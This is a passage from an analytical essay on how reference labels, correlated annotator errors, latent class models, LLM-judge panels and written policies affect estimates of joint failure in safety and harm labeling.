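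and the two-label formula understates joint failure by w/2. Suppose each team fails on 10% of the items, they disagree on 12%, and on 2% they give two different wrong labels. Both are wrong on 5%, but the two-label formula gives 4%. The covariance on a fixed item may also change with the oracle when there are more than two labels. And a disagreement no longer guarantees that one of the teams is right, so an adjudicator who simply picks the better of two labels may pick a wrong one.

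The identity also assumes that both teams' errors are measured against the same oracle. Researchers sometimes deliberately drop this assumption. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes a method by Gordon and colleagues that compares a classifier's predictions with each annotator's stable opinion, so there are as many sets of reference labels as annotators.

Suppose the first of the two opposed teams considers all the contested items harmless and the second considers them all harmful. Judged by its own standard, each team errs on 20% of the contested items and 8% of all items, and both teams err on 1% of the items. But they disagree on 21.2%, so the identity gives a joint error rate of (8 + 8 − 21.2) / 2 = −2.6%, which is impossible.

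A negative result like this is a useful warning. If two teams disagree more often than their failure rates allow, whoever calculated the rates can't have used the same reference labels for both. A positive result doesn't guarantee that they did, because two slightly different standards may produce a plausible but wrong figure.

### A dataset that got new reference labels

Reference labels do change in practice. WildGuardMix is a collection of 92,000 labeled examples for training and testing safety filters. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) took the labels for its training prompts from several sources. They had language models write prompts meant to be harmful or benign, and checked the labels with GPT-4. They used OpenAI's moderation tool to label prompts from real users. Other prompts came from older datasets written by annotators. In an audit of 500 items, GPT-4's prompt harm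 labels matched the majority of human annotators on 92%.

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had six university students relabel 1,275 of these prompts. To select prompts, the researchers trained three classifiers on a tenth of the English training data, ran them on the rest, and chose those with an average predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. The students, who couldn't see the original labels, wrote one sentence describing what the user wanted and rated the prompt on a four-point scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful".

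When Ferrao and colleagues reduced the four points to two, 27.5% of the prompts changed label, 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Both figures must be shares of all 1,275 prompts because they add up to 27.5%, though the paper's wording could suggest that 15.2% of the originally safe prompts changed. About 194 prompts therefore went from safe to harmful and 157 from harmful to safe. The share of originally safe prompts that were relabeled harmful is higher than 15.2%. If half of the prompts were originally safe, for instance, it would be about 30%.

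The changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall share of harmful prompts rose by only about three percentage points. Someone who compared only the totals would conclude that the two sets of labels were almost the same.

The effect on joint failure could be much larger. Suppose two filters reproduce the original labels perfectly, so they never disagree. Their joint failure rate is 0% against the original labels and 27.5% against the new ones. If two filters disagree on a relabeled prompt, the change doesn't affect their joint failure, because exactly one of them is wrong under either label.

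The 27.5% shouldn't be applied to the whole dataset, because the researchers picked prompts that were difficult for their classifiers. The earlier audit's 92% came from a different kind of sample, so the gap between 92% and 72.5% doesn't show that the original labels were worse than the audit suggested.

Some of the students' label changes probably corrected errors, though others may reflect a different oracle. Seventy percent of the selected prompts were adversarial, meaning that their writers had tried to disguise what they wanted. The students changed 18.7% of these from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the others. A person who works out what the user wants may well notice a harmful request that automatic labeling missed.

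Ferrao and colleagues also trained a classifier on each set of labels, keeping everything else the same. The new labels raised its average F1 score, which balances missed harms against false alarms, from 0.800 to 0.811 on held-out tests. This is weak evidence that the new labels are more correct, because the researchers give a margin of error of about 0.012 in either direction for another classifier with a similar score. The tests also have their own reference labels, so a better score shows only that the new labels are closer to the oracles behind those tests.

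Other changes look like differences of judgment. The students marked a request for an insult to use on someone with a hairy back as completely harmful, which many careful people would dispute. They also disagreed with each other on some of the 225 prompts that more than one student labeled, where their agreement beyond chance was 0.55 (1 is perfect agreement). Only one student relabeled each of the remaining 1,050 prompts, typically in about a minute.

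Two sets of labels can also differ without either containing an error if they answer different questions. WildGuard asks separately whether a prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. *CourtGuard* (2026) presents a moderation system that gives one safe-or-unsafe verdict, and argues that many of the system's mismatches with WildGuard's labels are therefore not simply annotation mistakes. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the prompt is harmful and the reply isn't, so no single verdict can match both labels. This can't explain the students' changes, because the students judged only prompts.

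Changing the reference label affects the joint failure rate in the same way whether the new label is a correction or just another reasonable opinion. If two teams chose the same label, and it matched the old reference but not the new one, they now count as failing together.

### Is shared judgment an error?

Perspectivists may object that two teams who both judge the contested items harmless are in agreement, and that calling this a correlated failure assumes that the people who consider the items harmful are right.

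The objection is strong against the 13% figure. Joint failures on clear items account for only 0.2 points of it, and the other 12.8 points are contested items that both teams called harmless. Reporting the correlation of 0.56 as a fact about the teams would present a moral judgment as a statistic, because it depends on counting the contested items as harmful. A developer who prefers the correlation of 0.05 is also making a moral judgment, because that figure depends on counting them as harmless.

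Agreement on contested items also isn't necessarily evidence of reliability. Suppose a company hires a team of comedians to label jokes about religion, and a second team of comedians to check the labels. The two teams will probably agree most of the time, perhaps without anyone making a mistake. But a believer who wants to know whether the labels protect her from ridicule learns very little from the second team, because she could have predicted its answers. By her standard, both teams mislabel most of the jokes she cares about in the same way, even if no comedian was careless.

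The objection is therefore right that teams shouldn't be blamed for reasonable labels, but it is wrong about redundancy. A second team's usefulness as a check depends on how often it catches what the first team missed, by the standard of the person relying on the labels. That rate is well defined even if several standards are reasonable. Because "failure" is a harsh word for a considered opinion, it would be fairer to say that both teams depart from the believer's standard on 13% of the items and from the comedians' standard on 1%.

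## Can shared errors be estimated from the labels alone?

Every failure rate so far has depended on specifying an oracle. Doctors face a similar problem when no test for a disease is perfect, and statisticians have long estimated the error rates of such tests from the test results alone. If their methods worked on harm labels, we could estimate labeling errors without first agreeing on reference labels.

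Statisticians designed these methods for questions that have a correct answer nobody knows. If there is no correct answer to whether a contested joke is harmful, the methods will still produce error rates for its labels.

### Estimating a hidden answer

In 1979 A. P. Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate observers' error rates without knowing the correct answers. It starts with a guess at each item's label, such as the majority's choice. It uses these guesses to estimate each observer's error rate, then improves the guesses by giving more weight to reliable observers. These two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

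The theory behind this is called a latent class model. Each item belongs to one of two hidden classes, which we hope are "harmful" and "harmless". Let π be the share of harmful items. Each annotator has a sensitivity, Se, the probability of labeling a harmful item "harmful", and a specificity, Sp, the probability of labeling a harmless item "not harmful". The probability that three annotators all choose "harmful" is then

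π × Se₁Se₂Se₃ + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − Sp₃)

and the other seven combinations of labels have similar formulas. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that annotators err independently within each class.

Suppose three annotators label 1,000 jokes about religion:

| Annotators who chose "harmful" | Jokes |
|---|---|
| All three | 365 |
| Two (45 jokes for each pair) | 135 |
| One (45 jokes for each annotator) | 135 |
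| None | 365 |

With only the first two annotators' labels, we couldn't work out their error rates. They disagree on 180 jokes. Perhaps each is wrong on 10% of the jokes, or perhaps the first is always right and the second is wrong on 18%. Both explanations fit exactly. The third annotator rules out the second explanation, because someone who was always right would agree with the third annotator more often than the second one does, and here every pair agrees equally often. The solution is that half of the jokes are harmful and each annotator is wrong 10% of the time. (This assumes, as Platanios and colleagues did, that annotators do better than chance.)

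At least three annotators are needed because the data must supply at least as many separate quantities as there are unknowns. With r annotators there are 2^r combinations of labels, and their shares add up to 1, so the data supply 2^r − 1 separate quantities. The unknowns are π and two accuracy figures for each annotator. If annotators can share errors, each pair adds two more unknowns, one covariance for harmful items and one for harmless items.

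| Annotators | Quantities in the data | Unknowns, independent errors | Unknowns, errors shared by pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 31 |

Three annotators are enough only if their errors are independent. Five seem to be enough even with shared errors, but having as many known quantities as unknowns doesn't guarantee a single solution, and the last column includes only dependence between pairs of annotators. If errors can depend on each other in any way, there are 2^(r+1) − 1 unknowns for any number of annotators r, more than twice as many as the quantities the data provide.

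### Why the independence assumption usually fails

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that errors are independent on a fixed item. A latent class model with independent errors makes the much stronger assumption that they are independent across all items in a class, which in effect requires all harmful items to be equally hard for a given annotator. If some harmful replies are subtle, annotators will tend to miss the same ones.

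Medical tests can also share errors. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (2023) explains that severe cases are easier for every test to detect, and that tests with the same mechanism also tend to fail together. Its main example is melioidosis, a bacterial infection, for which four of the five tests look for antibodies and the fifth grows the bacteria in a culture. In simulations based on this example, wrongly assuming that the tests erred independently gave biased estimates of their error rates. Treating the culture as perfect was worse, because the simulated culture missed about a third of infections. When an antibody test correctly detected one of these, the analysis counted a false alarm, so the estimated specificity of the antibody tests was 10 to 20 percentage points too low.

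An analyst can add shared errors to the model, but has to choose a form for them. In medical testing, for example, difficulty might vary smoothly from patient to patient, or some patients might be so clear that every test gets them right. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, found that models with different forms of dependence can fit the same data about equally well and still give different error rates. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of research on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that the two usual forms are typically very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests, and that using even ten is rarely realistic. Few harm datasets have ten labels per item either.

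Checking how well the independent model fits doesn't reliably reveal which errors are shared. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated 504,000 datasets with four tests, in which only tests 1 and 2 shared errors. The standard checks detected a problem in 65% to 74% of the datasets. But they picked out tests 1 and 2 only 10% to 12% of the time, and 50% to 65% of the time they wrongly suggested that tests 3 and 4 were dependent.

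The likely reason is that the model treats agreement between tests 1 and 2 as evidence of their accuracy. It moves the hidden class toward whatever those two tests agree on, so the agreement between tests 3 and 4 looks unexplained. The estimates fit this explanation, since the model typically overestimated the sensitivity of tests 1 and 2 by about nine percentage points and underestimated the specificity of tests 3 and 4. If two annotators share a mistaken belief about a drug, the same method could rate them as the most reliable on the team.

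Knowing in advance which tests share errors helps a lot. In *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (2026), Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues got much better estimates when they specified which pairs were dependent than when they used a model that assumed independent errors, though the results varied. When they allowed for dependence between any pair, the model often failed to converge if the dependence was complex. Doctors can identify which tests detect the same antibodies. A company may know which annotators had the same training, but listing the opinions they share is harder.

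Asking more people to review a label may not help either. Suppose a reviewer approves a correct label 90% of the time and an incorrect one 20% of the time. Each approval multiplies the odds that the label is correct by 4.5, so three independent approvals raise its probability from 50% to about 99%. But if a shared bias makes reviewers approve this particular incorrect label 90% of the time too, their approvals provide no evidence, and the probability should stay at 50%. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that a method that assumes independence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label in this way. They recommend switching to a different source of evidence, such as a fresh label or an arbitrator. Having annotators review their own explanations, as in VariErr, might also help, because it produces evidence that the labels don't contain.

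### When the hidden class isn't harm

These difficulties arise even if every joke has a correct label. If the labels are contested, we also have to ask what the two hidden classes are.

Suppose the three annotators react to swearing. Each calls a joke with a swear word harmful 90% of the time and any other joke harmful 10% of the time, and half of the 1,000 jokes contain a swear word. This produces exactly the counts in the table of jokes above. The latent class model correctly finds the two groups, jokes with swearing and jokes without, but nothing in the labels shows that the jokes with swearing are the harmful ones.

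A believer might instead say that a joke is harmful if it demeans believers. Suppose 300 of the jokes with swearing and 200 of the others do this. A third person might consider all the jokes harmless.

| Jokes that count as harmful | Error rate of each annotator | Two given annotators both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Those with swearing | 10% | 1% |
| Those that demean believers | 42% | 33% |
| None | 50% | 41% |

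All three rows describe the same labels. A latent class model that assumes independent errors always gives the first row, because the annotators' errors are independent only on that reading. On the other two readings, their errors are strongly related. The model therefore can't rule out that the annotators share a mistaken outlook, because it counts any outlook they share as the truth.

More annotators who react to swearing would make the first row look even better. With a fourth, there would be six degrees of freedom for testing the model's fit, and the model would pass. Adding annotators who react to demeaning jokes would help more. Two classes would no longer fit the labels, and four classes could separate the jokes by both swearing and demeaning content. But somebody would still have to decide which of these makes a joke harmful.

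The method also treats a dissenting annotator as probably mistaken. If two of the three annotators call a joke harmful, the model gives a 90% probability that it belongs to the harmful class. That is sensible for a blood test with a known false-alarm rate, but for a joke it turns a difference of opinion into high confidence that the joke is harmful.

Medical researchers recognize a milder version of this problem. In *Diagnostic accuracy in the presence of an imperfect reference standard*, Asselineau, Perez and colleagues describe latent class models as defining true disease status statistically. In medicine, someone may later find a better test and check whether the statistical class matches the disease. The harm label on a contested joke may never be checked this way, because people who disagree about harm would also disagree about which test is better.

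### What disagreement can rule out

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) works out which error rates are logically possible given how the judges agreed and disagreed. This is less informative than an estimate of the rates, but it doesn't require assuming that errors are independent.

Suppose a company requires each of two labeling teams to be wrong on at most 5% of items. If both meet the requirement, they can disagree on at most 10% of the items, since one team is wrong each time they disagree. The like-minded teams in the earlier 100-item example disagreed on 14%, so at least one of them fails the requirement, whichever oracle is right. Similarly, the DICES experts and the crowd's majority labeled 34% of the conversations differently, so under any single set of correct labels, at least one of them is wrong on at least 17%.

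With more than two labels, Corrada-Emmanuel checks every possible mix of correct answers to see whether all the judges could meet the requirement. If no mix allows it, the alarm goes off. He demonstrates this on 25 comparisons between pairs of chatbot replies. GPT-4 and a group of researchers had each graded every comparison as a win for the first reply, a win for the second or a tie. He reports that GPT-4 and the researchers can't both be right on more than half of each kind of comparison.

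His published counts don't support this. Suppose the correct answers are 7 wins for the first reply, 13 for the second and 5 ties. GPT-4 could be right on 5, 10 and 5 of these, and the researchers on 4, 13 and 3, more than half of each kind. This is consistent with every agreement and disagreement he lists, so the alarm shouldn't have gone off. The mistake is in the example and doesn't affect the reasoning behind the method.

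An alarm proves that no single set of reference labels would let all the judges pass. It doesn't identify which judge is at fault, and the judges may not be at fault at all. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that the test may have no correct answers. If believers and comedians each label jokes by their own standard, they may set off the alarm without anyone making a mistake.

If the alarm doesn't go off, that proves much less, because errors the judges share don't show up as disagreements, just as errors shared by both teams don't in back-to-back testing. Corrada-Emmanuel also suggests treating a proposed answer key as one more judge. If the alarm then goes off, either the key or the judges may be wrong, and we can't tell which by logic alone.

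### How many independent judges is a panel worth?

Researchers who measure shared errors in panels of language models usually supply reference labels, and often summarize the result as an effective number of judges. Suppose k judges are about equally accurate and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The average of their errors then varies as much as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

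independent judges would. If ρ is 0, the panel is worth all k judges, and if ρ is 1, it is worth one. Adding judges can't raise the number above 1/ρ. The formula describes how much the average varies, and doesn't predict how often a majority vote is right.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) made ten judges from five smaller open models by prompting each in two styles, and also tested newer commercial models.

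| Panel | Task | Reference label | ρ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's nine judges | How one sentence bears on another | Most common label from 100 people | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli's nine judges | Choosing the better reply | Benchmark's answer | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues' ten judges | Choosing the better reply | Benchmark's answer | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues' ten judges | Choosing the better reply, safety dataset | Dataset's preferred reply | 0.27 | 2.9 |
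| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Choosing the better reply, safety dataset | Dataset's preferred reply | 0.60 | 1.4 |

Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs in the first row, barely more than its best member's 71.8%. Weighting the votes by Dawid and Skene's method lowered the panel's accuracy to 70.7%. In both studies, errors were roughly as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had already found that more accurate models have more correlated errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses.

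These numbers depend on the reference labels, as error rates do. Nine teams similar to the like-minded ones in the 100-item example would be worth about 6.5 independent teams if the contested items were harmless and about 1.6 if they were harmful, even though the teams' labels would be the same in both cases.

Hossain and colleagues found the same dependence in real data, although they were studying corrupted labels rather than moral disagreement. When they reversed up to 10% of the reference labels at random, ρ rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. They then reversed 20% of the labels in another dataset, choosing pairs on which judges with a known bias tended to agree. The judges' votes stayed the same, but the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0 even though the majority was now wrong more often. A dispute about harm resembles the second change more than the first because it reverses the labels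 of similar items together.

### Do the judges fail where people disagree?

If a panel's shared "errors" fall mostly on items that divide people, some of them may be reasonable answers that differ from the reference. Kohli's data can be used to check this, because 100 people labeled each sentence pair. Kohli sampled equally from pairs with low, medium and high human disagreement. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Of those 51, 36 were in the third with the most disagreement and only 5 in the third with the least. About 17 would fall in each third if human disagreement made no difference. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the people chose the reference label.

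Many of the panel's worst failures are on items where the reference label is doubtful, but that doesn't explain all of the correlation. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only about 2.7 independent ones.

Kohli also estimated an effective number for people by drawing ten labels at random from the 100 that each item had received. Ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. The ten labels had only the item in common, so the whole reduction comes from some items dividing people more than others. A panel of people who never influenced each other and made no careless mistakes could get a similar result just by disagreeing about some of the items.

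Kohli concludes that difficulty explains little of the models' correlation because it accounts for only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the 94% expected from independent judges. However, Kohli measures difficulty by sorting items into three groups based on how much humans disagreed about them. Items in the same group may still differ greatly in how hard they are for language models, and in Eckhardt and Lee's model such differences are enough to cause joint failures.

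Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, made a similar check with models that graded essays, dialogues and chatbot replies against written criteria. Three other models repeated 96% of the errors about which one model was most confident, when about 50% would be expected if the models erred independently. On the datasets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed about 62 of the 72 confident errors. Whether that is unusually high depends on how often they disagreed about all the other answers. The raters were unanimous about the remaining ten, so human disagreement can't account for those errors.

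Hossain and colleagues' safety dataset is the closest of these to harm labeling, but random label reversals can't show whether the judges' shared errors occur on replies people disagree about. The DICES conversations would allow a better test, because more than a hundred people rated each one for safety. Researchers could have a panel of models label them and count how many of the conversations that every model got "wrong" had also split the raters.

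## Can a written policy supply the correct answer?

The statistical methods estimate the correct answers from the labels. A company can instead write a policy and count a label as wrong if it departs from the policy. Annotators then only have to decide whether the policy covers a joke about a religion, and nobody has to settle whether the joke is really harmful. Two teams fail together when both misapply the policy to the same joke.

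### Asking for opinions or for a rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguished descriptive from prescriptive labeling. Descriptive labeling asks annotators for their own views, so the dataset works like a survey. Prescriptive labeling asks them to apply a single view that the dataset's makers have written into guidelines. A researcher studying opinions about hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a platform enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues objected mainly to datasets that do neither, whose makers leave annotators' opinions unmanaged.

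In descriptive labeling, a disagreement may reflect a real difference of belief or an annotator's mistake, and there is no reference label to tell them apart. In prescriptive labeling, a disagreement means that an annotator misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate.

To compare the two, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Every group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

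| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa adjusts agreement for chance. The detailed guidelines raised agreement a great deal, but the short definition didn't raise it. Annotators given only the definition also tended to disagree about the same posts as annotators giving their personal views, so they were probably relying on their own opinions too.

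The experiment shows that detailed guidelines can make people agree. It doesn't show that they applied the guidelines correctly, because Röttger and colleagues compared the annotators only with each other. The researchers also expected some subjectivity to remain, since no guidelines can cover every possible post.

Later work supports this. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes a test set of posts from the social network Bluesky. Two annotators using finalized guidelines agreed on every post in a subset of safe posts. But they disagreed on 31 of the randomly selected posts, and on 283 posts in the two subsets that moderators had acted on or nearly acted on. Most disagreements were about rudeness, intolerance and threats.

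### Classifiers that take a policy as input

A conventional safety classifier learns what counts as harmful from labeled examples, so changing the policy may require new labels and more training. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that OpenAI released in October 2025, the developer supplies the policy along with the text to be classified. The model reasons in writing about how the policy applies, then gives a label. OpenAI advertises this as "Bring your own policy" in the model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. The company has also published ready-made policies on teenagers' safety, with advice from groups such as Common Sense Media.

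OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model was 46.3% accurate on an internal test, compared with 43.2% for the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking. The test gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them, so a model could score low overall while being accurate on each policy. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but with ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would score about 46%.

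OpenAI counted an answer as correct if it matched its "golden set" labels. It doesn't explain who assigned these labels or what they did when a policy was unclear, so the score measures agreement with someone's earlier reading of the policies. For ToxicChat, a public benchmark of queries to a chatbot, OpenAI gave the models a short prompt adapted from its own policies and scored them against the benchmark's labels. A model that applied the prompt perfectly could still lose points wherever OpenAI and the benchmark's makers disagreed about what was toxic.

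OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. Perhaps the examples show how a company interprets its policy, which the text alone doesn't.

Some classifiers also rely little on the policy. In a test reported in *LPG* (2026), researchers took texts that violated at least one rule in a policy and deleted only the violated rules, so the correct label became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to "safe" on 64% of the texts, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model specialized for this kind of task, did so on only 36%. It had apparently learned what is usually unsafe and kept applying that. Two classifiers with similar training could both do this and mislabel the same items under an unusual policy.

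### One reply and two readings

Suppose a company writes this policy for replies about drugs:

1. Label a reply harmful if it gives instructions that help someone misuse a drug.
2. Do not label a reply harmful for giving safety information.

A user tells a chatbot that he will take a party drug on Saturday whatever anyone says. The chatbot advises him to start with half the usual dose, wait two hours before deciding whether to take more, and avoid alcohol.

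Ann labels the reply harmful. She reasons that taking a party drug is misuse, and that advice on how much to take and when amounts to instructions for misuse. She reads rule 2 as protecting information such as a list of side effects, not a dosing schedule.

Ben labels the reply not harmful. Everything in it makes Saturday less dangerous, so it is safety information. The user has already decided to take the drug, so the reply doesn't help him do anything he wouldn't have done anyway.

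Neither Ann nor Ben has misread the reply or ignored the policy. The company could add a rule that advice about doses always counts as instructions, which would make Ann right. But the next reply might warn that most people who end up in hospital took more than two tablets, and Ann and Ben could disagree about whether that is advice about doses.

Reference labels in existing datasets sometimes hide a choice like this. Oesterling and colleagues found annotators who labeled a reply unsafe if the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The reference label for such replies is "safe", but Oesterling and colleagues think the annotators' view was reasonable, because the policy doesn't settle the question.

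### How often do readers of the same text disagree?

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three models judge whether 5,000 replies complied with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior. Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 agreed on 68% of the replies, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 72%, and o3 and Gemini on 77%. If every reply had one correct verdict, the error rates of Claude and o3 would have to average at least 16%.

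Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these disagreements to differences in interpretation rather than oversights. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot provided one. o3 judged the reply compliant because nothing in it was false, while Claude judged it non-compliant because leaving out well-established theories conflicts with the spec's requirement of factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues designed the prompts to force conflicts between values, so disagreement is probably less common on ordinary prompts.

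*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports a lot of disagreement even on ordinary conversations. Five open models applied 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. For 20 of the rules, the models failed to reach a unanimous verdict on more than half of the conversations, and for two rules, on more than 85%. One of those two required a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to interpret when the reply is a recipe. A single dissenter was enough to break unanimity, so any two of the models would have disagreed less often than these figures.

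Random variation explains only part of such disagreement. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that models judging customer-support dialogues mostly repeated their verdicts when given the same request again. In 36 cases, a customer only hinted at circumstances that would qualify for an exception to a rule. Between 43% and 92% of the verdicts in these cases followed the literal reading, depending on the model.

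In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), models were less likely to judge that a Model Spec rule had been violated when they saw it among all 57 rules than when they saw it alone. That can be reasonable if another rule contains an exception, but it also means that two teams may apply different standards because one saw a longer document.

Most of this evidence is about models. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) asked people to apply 20 campus speech policies to 20 real controversies, with 30 Americans of mixed politics judging each policy. If a share x of the raters think a policy permits a case, the case scores 4x(1 − x), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. A six-to-four split scores 0.96. The scores are meaningful only for comparing policies tested on the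 same cases and raters, so they don't give a general rate of human disagreement. When Dong and colleagues used a language model to simulate the raters, the resulting ranking of policies by ambiguity correlated only moderately (0.48) with the human ranking. Disagreement between models is therefore an imperfect guide to where people will disagree.

More detailed rules reduce ambiguity but don't eliminate it. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026), who work at Reddit, used a language model to audit more than 193,000 of the site's moderation decisions. In a representative sample, the model classified the rules as ambiguous for 18.3% of the decisions. When the model was given more detailed versions of the same community rules, the ambiguous share fell by 10.8 percentage points.

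The choice of details can matter as much as their number. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested how well models decide which requirements software can check automatically. The models were right on 57.7% of the cases they resolved when the instructions included one set of eight worked examples, and on 75.9% when the instructions included a different, equally correct set of eight.

### When the policy allows both labels

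Where the text supports two verdicts, a company can accept both, much as a software specification can tolerate either an alarm or silence near a threshold. Two teams can then disagree without either failing. If a is the share of items on which they disagree and the policy allows both labels, the earlier identity becomes

P(both wrong) = (pA + pB − d + a) / 2

Suppose each team mislabels 3% of the items, and the teams disagree on 12%, including 8% where the policy allows both labels. Exactly one team is wrong on the remaining 4%, so both teams are wrong on (3% + 3% − 4%) / 2 = 1% of the items. If the formula counted all 12% as errors by one team, it would give −3%.

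O'Herlihy and Català's audit suggests that the correction can be large. In a sample with many contested cases, a moderation model disagreed with the human label on 6,760 decisions. Ordinary accuracy scores would count all of these as errors, but another language model, interpreting the rules as an auditor, judged that they could support the moderation model's decision in 80.6% of them. The auditor may too often judge a decision defensible.

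### Misapplying a policy and following a faulty one

For many items, the policy can support only one verdict, and a team that gives the other has misapplied it. The coincident-failure models fit these items well, with the policy as the oracle and θ(x) as the probability that a randomly drawn team misapplies it to item x. In about 6% of the Reddit decisions, the model and the human moderators agreed on a decision that, according to the auditor, no rule supported. If the auditor was right, these were coincident failures.

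*SafePyramid* (2026) tests more directly whether systems misapply a policy, because it removes ambiguous or disputed cases before scoring. It describes the 15 systems it tested as far from reliable even on the remaining cases, especially when one rule depends on another.

A team can apply a faulty policy correctly and still give the wrong label. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found an example in the Model Spec. Under one rule, the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice with a disclaimer. When chatbots explained how to perform CPR, the models acting as judges marked the replies as violations. Ahmed and colleagues blame both the judges' narrow reading and the rule's wording. Adding judges who read the rule just as literally would only increase agreement on the wrong label.

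Suppose a policy gives the wrong label for 10% of items, judged by the purpose it was meant to serve. Two teams apply it separately, and each misapplies it to 5% of items of every kind. More training lowers this rate to 1%.

| | 5% misapplication | 1% misapplication |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of each team, by the policy | 5% | 1% |
| Joint failure, by the policy | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| Failure rate of each team, by its purpose | 14% | 10.8% |
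| Joint failure, by its purpose | 9.3% | 9.8% |

Training almost eliminates joint failure when labels are judged against the policy, but makes it slightly more common when they are judged against the policy's purpose, because a team that misapplies a faulty rule sometimes gives the right label by accident. The first two rows can't show the rule's fault, because labels there are scored as correct whenever they follow the policy.

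Calling a policy faulty requires a standard other than its wording. For CPR, the rule's purpose of preventing harm is enough, and hardly anyone would dispute it. But if a policy labels every joke about a religion harmful, a comedian will call it faulty and a believer may not, so their dispute about the joke becomes a dispute about the policy.

A policy can also contradict itself. Zhang and colleagues describe a request for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. OpenAI's models all refused, in keeping with the Model Spec's requirement of factual accuracy. But the spec also requires them to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. If both rules apply in full, the models violate the spec whether they write the essay or refuse, so there is no correct reply to compare theirs with.

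### Who decides the hard cases?

Courts deal with unclear laws partly by deciding cases and treating the decisions as precedents. Dataset makers do something similar on a small scale. The two Bluesky annotators discussed their 31 disagreements about random posts, settled 21 of them and improved the guidelines. A third annotator decided the other ten and all 283 disagreements in the other two subsets.

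Adjudication gives every disputed item a reference label, and the rulings can guide later labeling. But if a panel sides with Ann about the party drug, Ben's label is counted as an error, although it was defensible when he gave it. The ruling adds to the policy, so it shouldn't count against him in an assessment of how well he applied the earlier version.

Appeals can expose items that both teams mislabeled, because the person affected can object even when every annotator agreed. A panel that can only apply the policy will correct misapplied rules but leave faulty ones in place, so it also needs the power to change the rules. Appeals work much better for removed posts than for training data, because a believer who would object to the label on a joke will probably never see that label.

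The rulings also need a source of authority. A pharmacologist on the panel can say whether a dose is safe, but has no special authority on whether believers should have to put up with a joke.

There is a good case for accepting a consistent ruling anyway, because people can follow a rule only if they can predict how others will apply it. This is one reason American courts may strike down criminal laws that are too vague. Röttger and colleagues add that written guidelines make the chosen view visible, so people can challenge it much more easily than an annotator's unstated opinion.

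However, consistency can't determine which view to choose. In a study by He and colleagues, models generally agreed more when they all had to use the same method of interpretation. But narrow and broad readings of the same rule sometimes produced opposite verdicts, so a company could get more agreement by imposing either one. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing one belief for everybody can exclude minorities who had no part in the choice.

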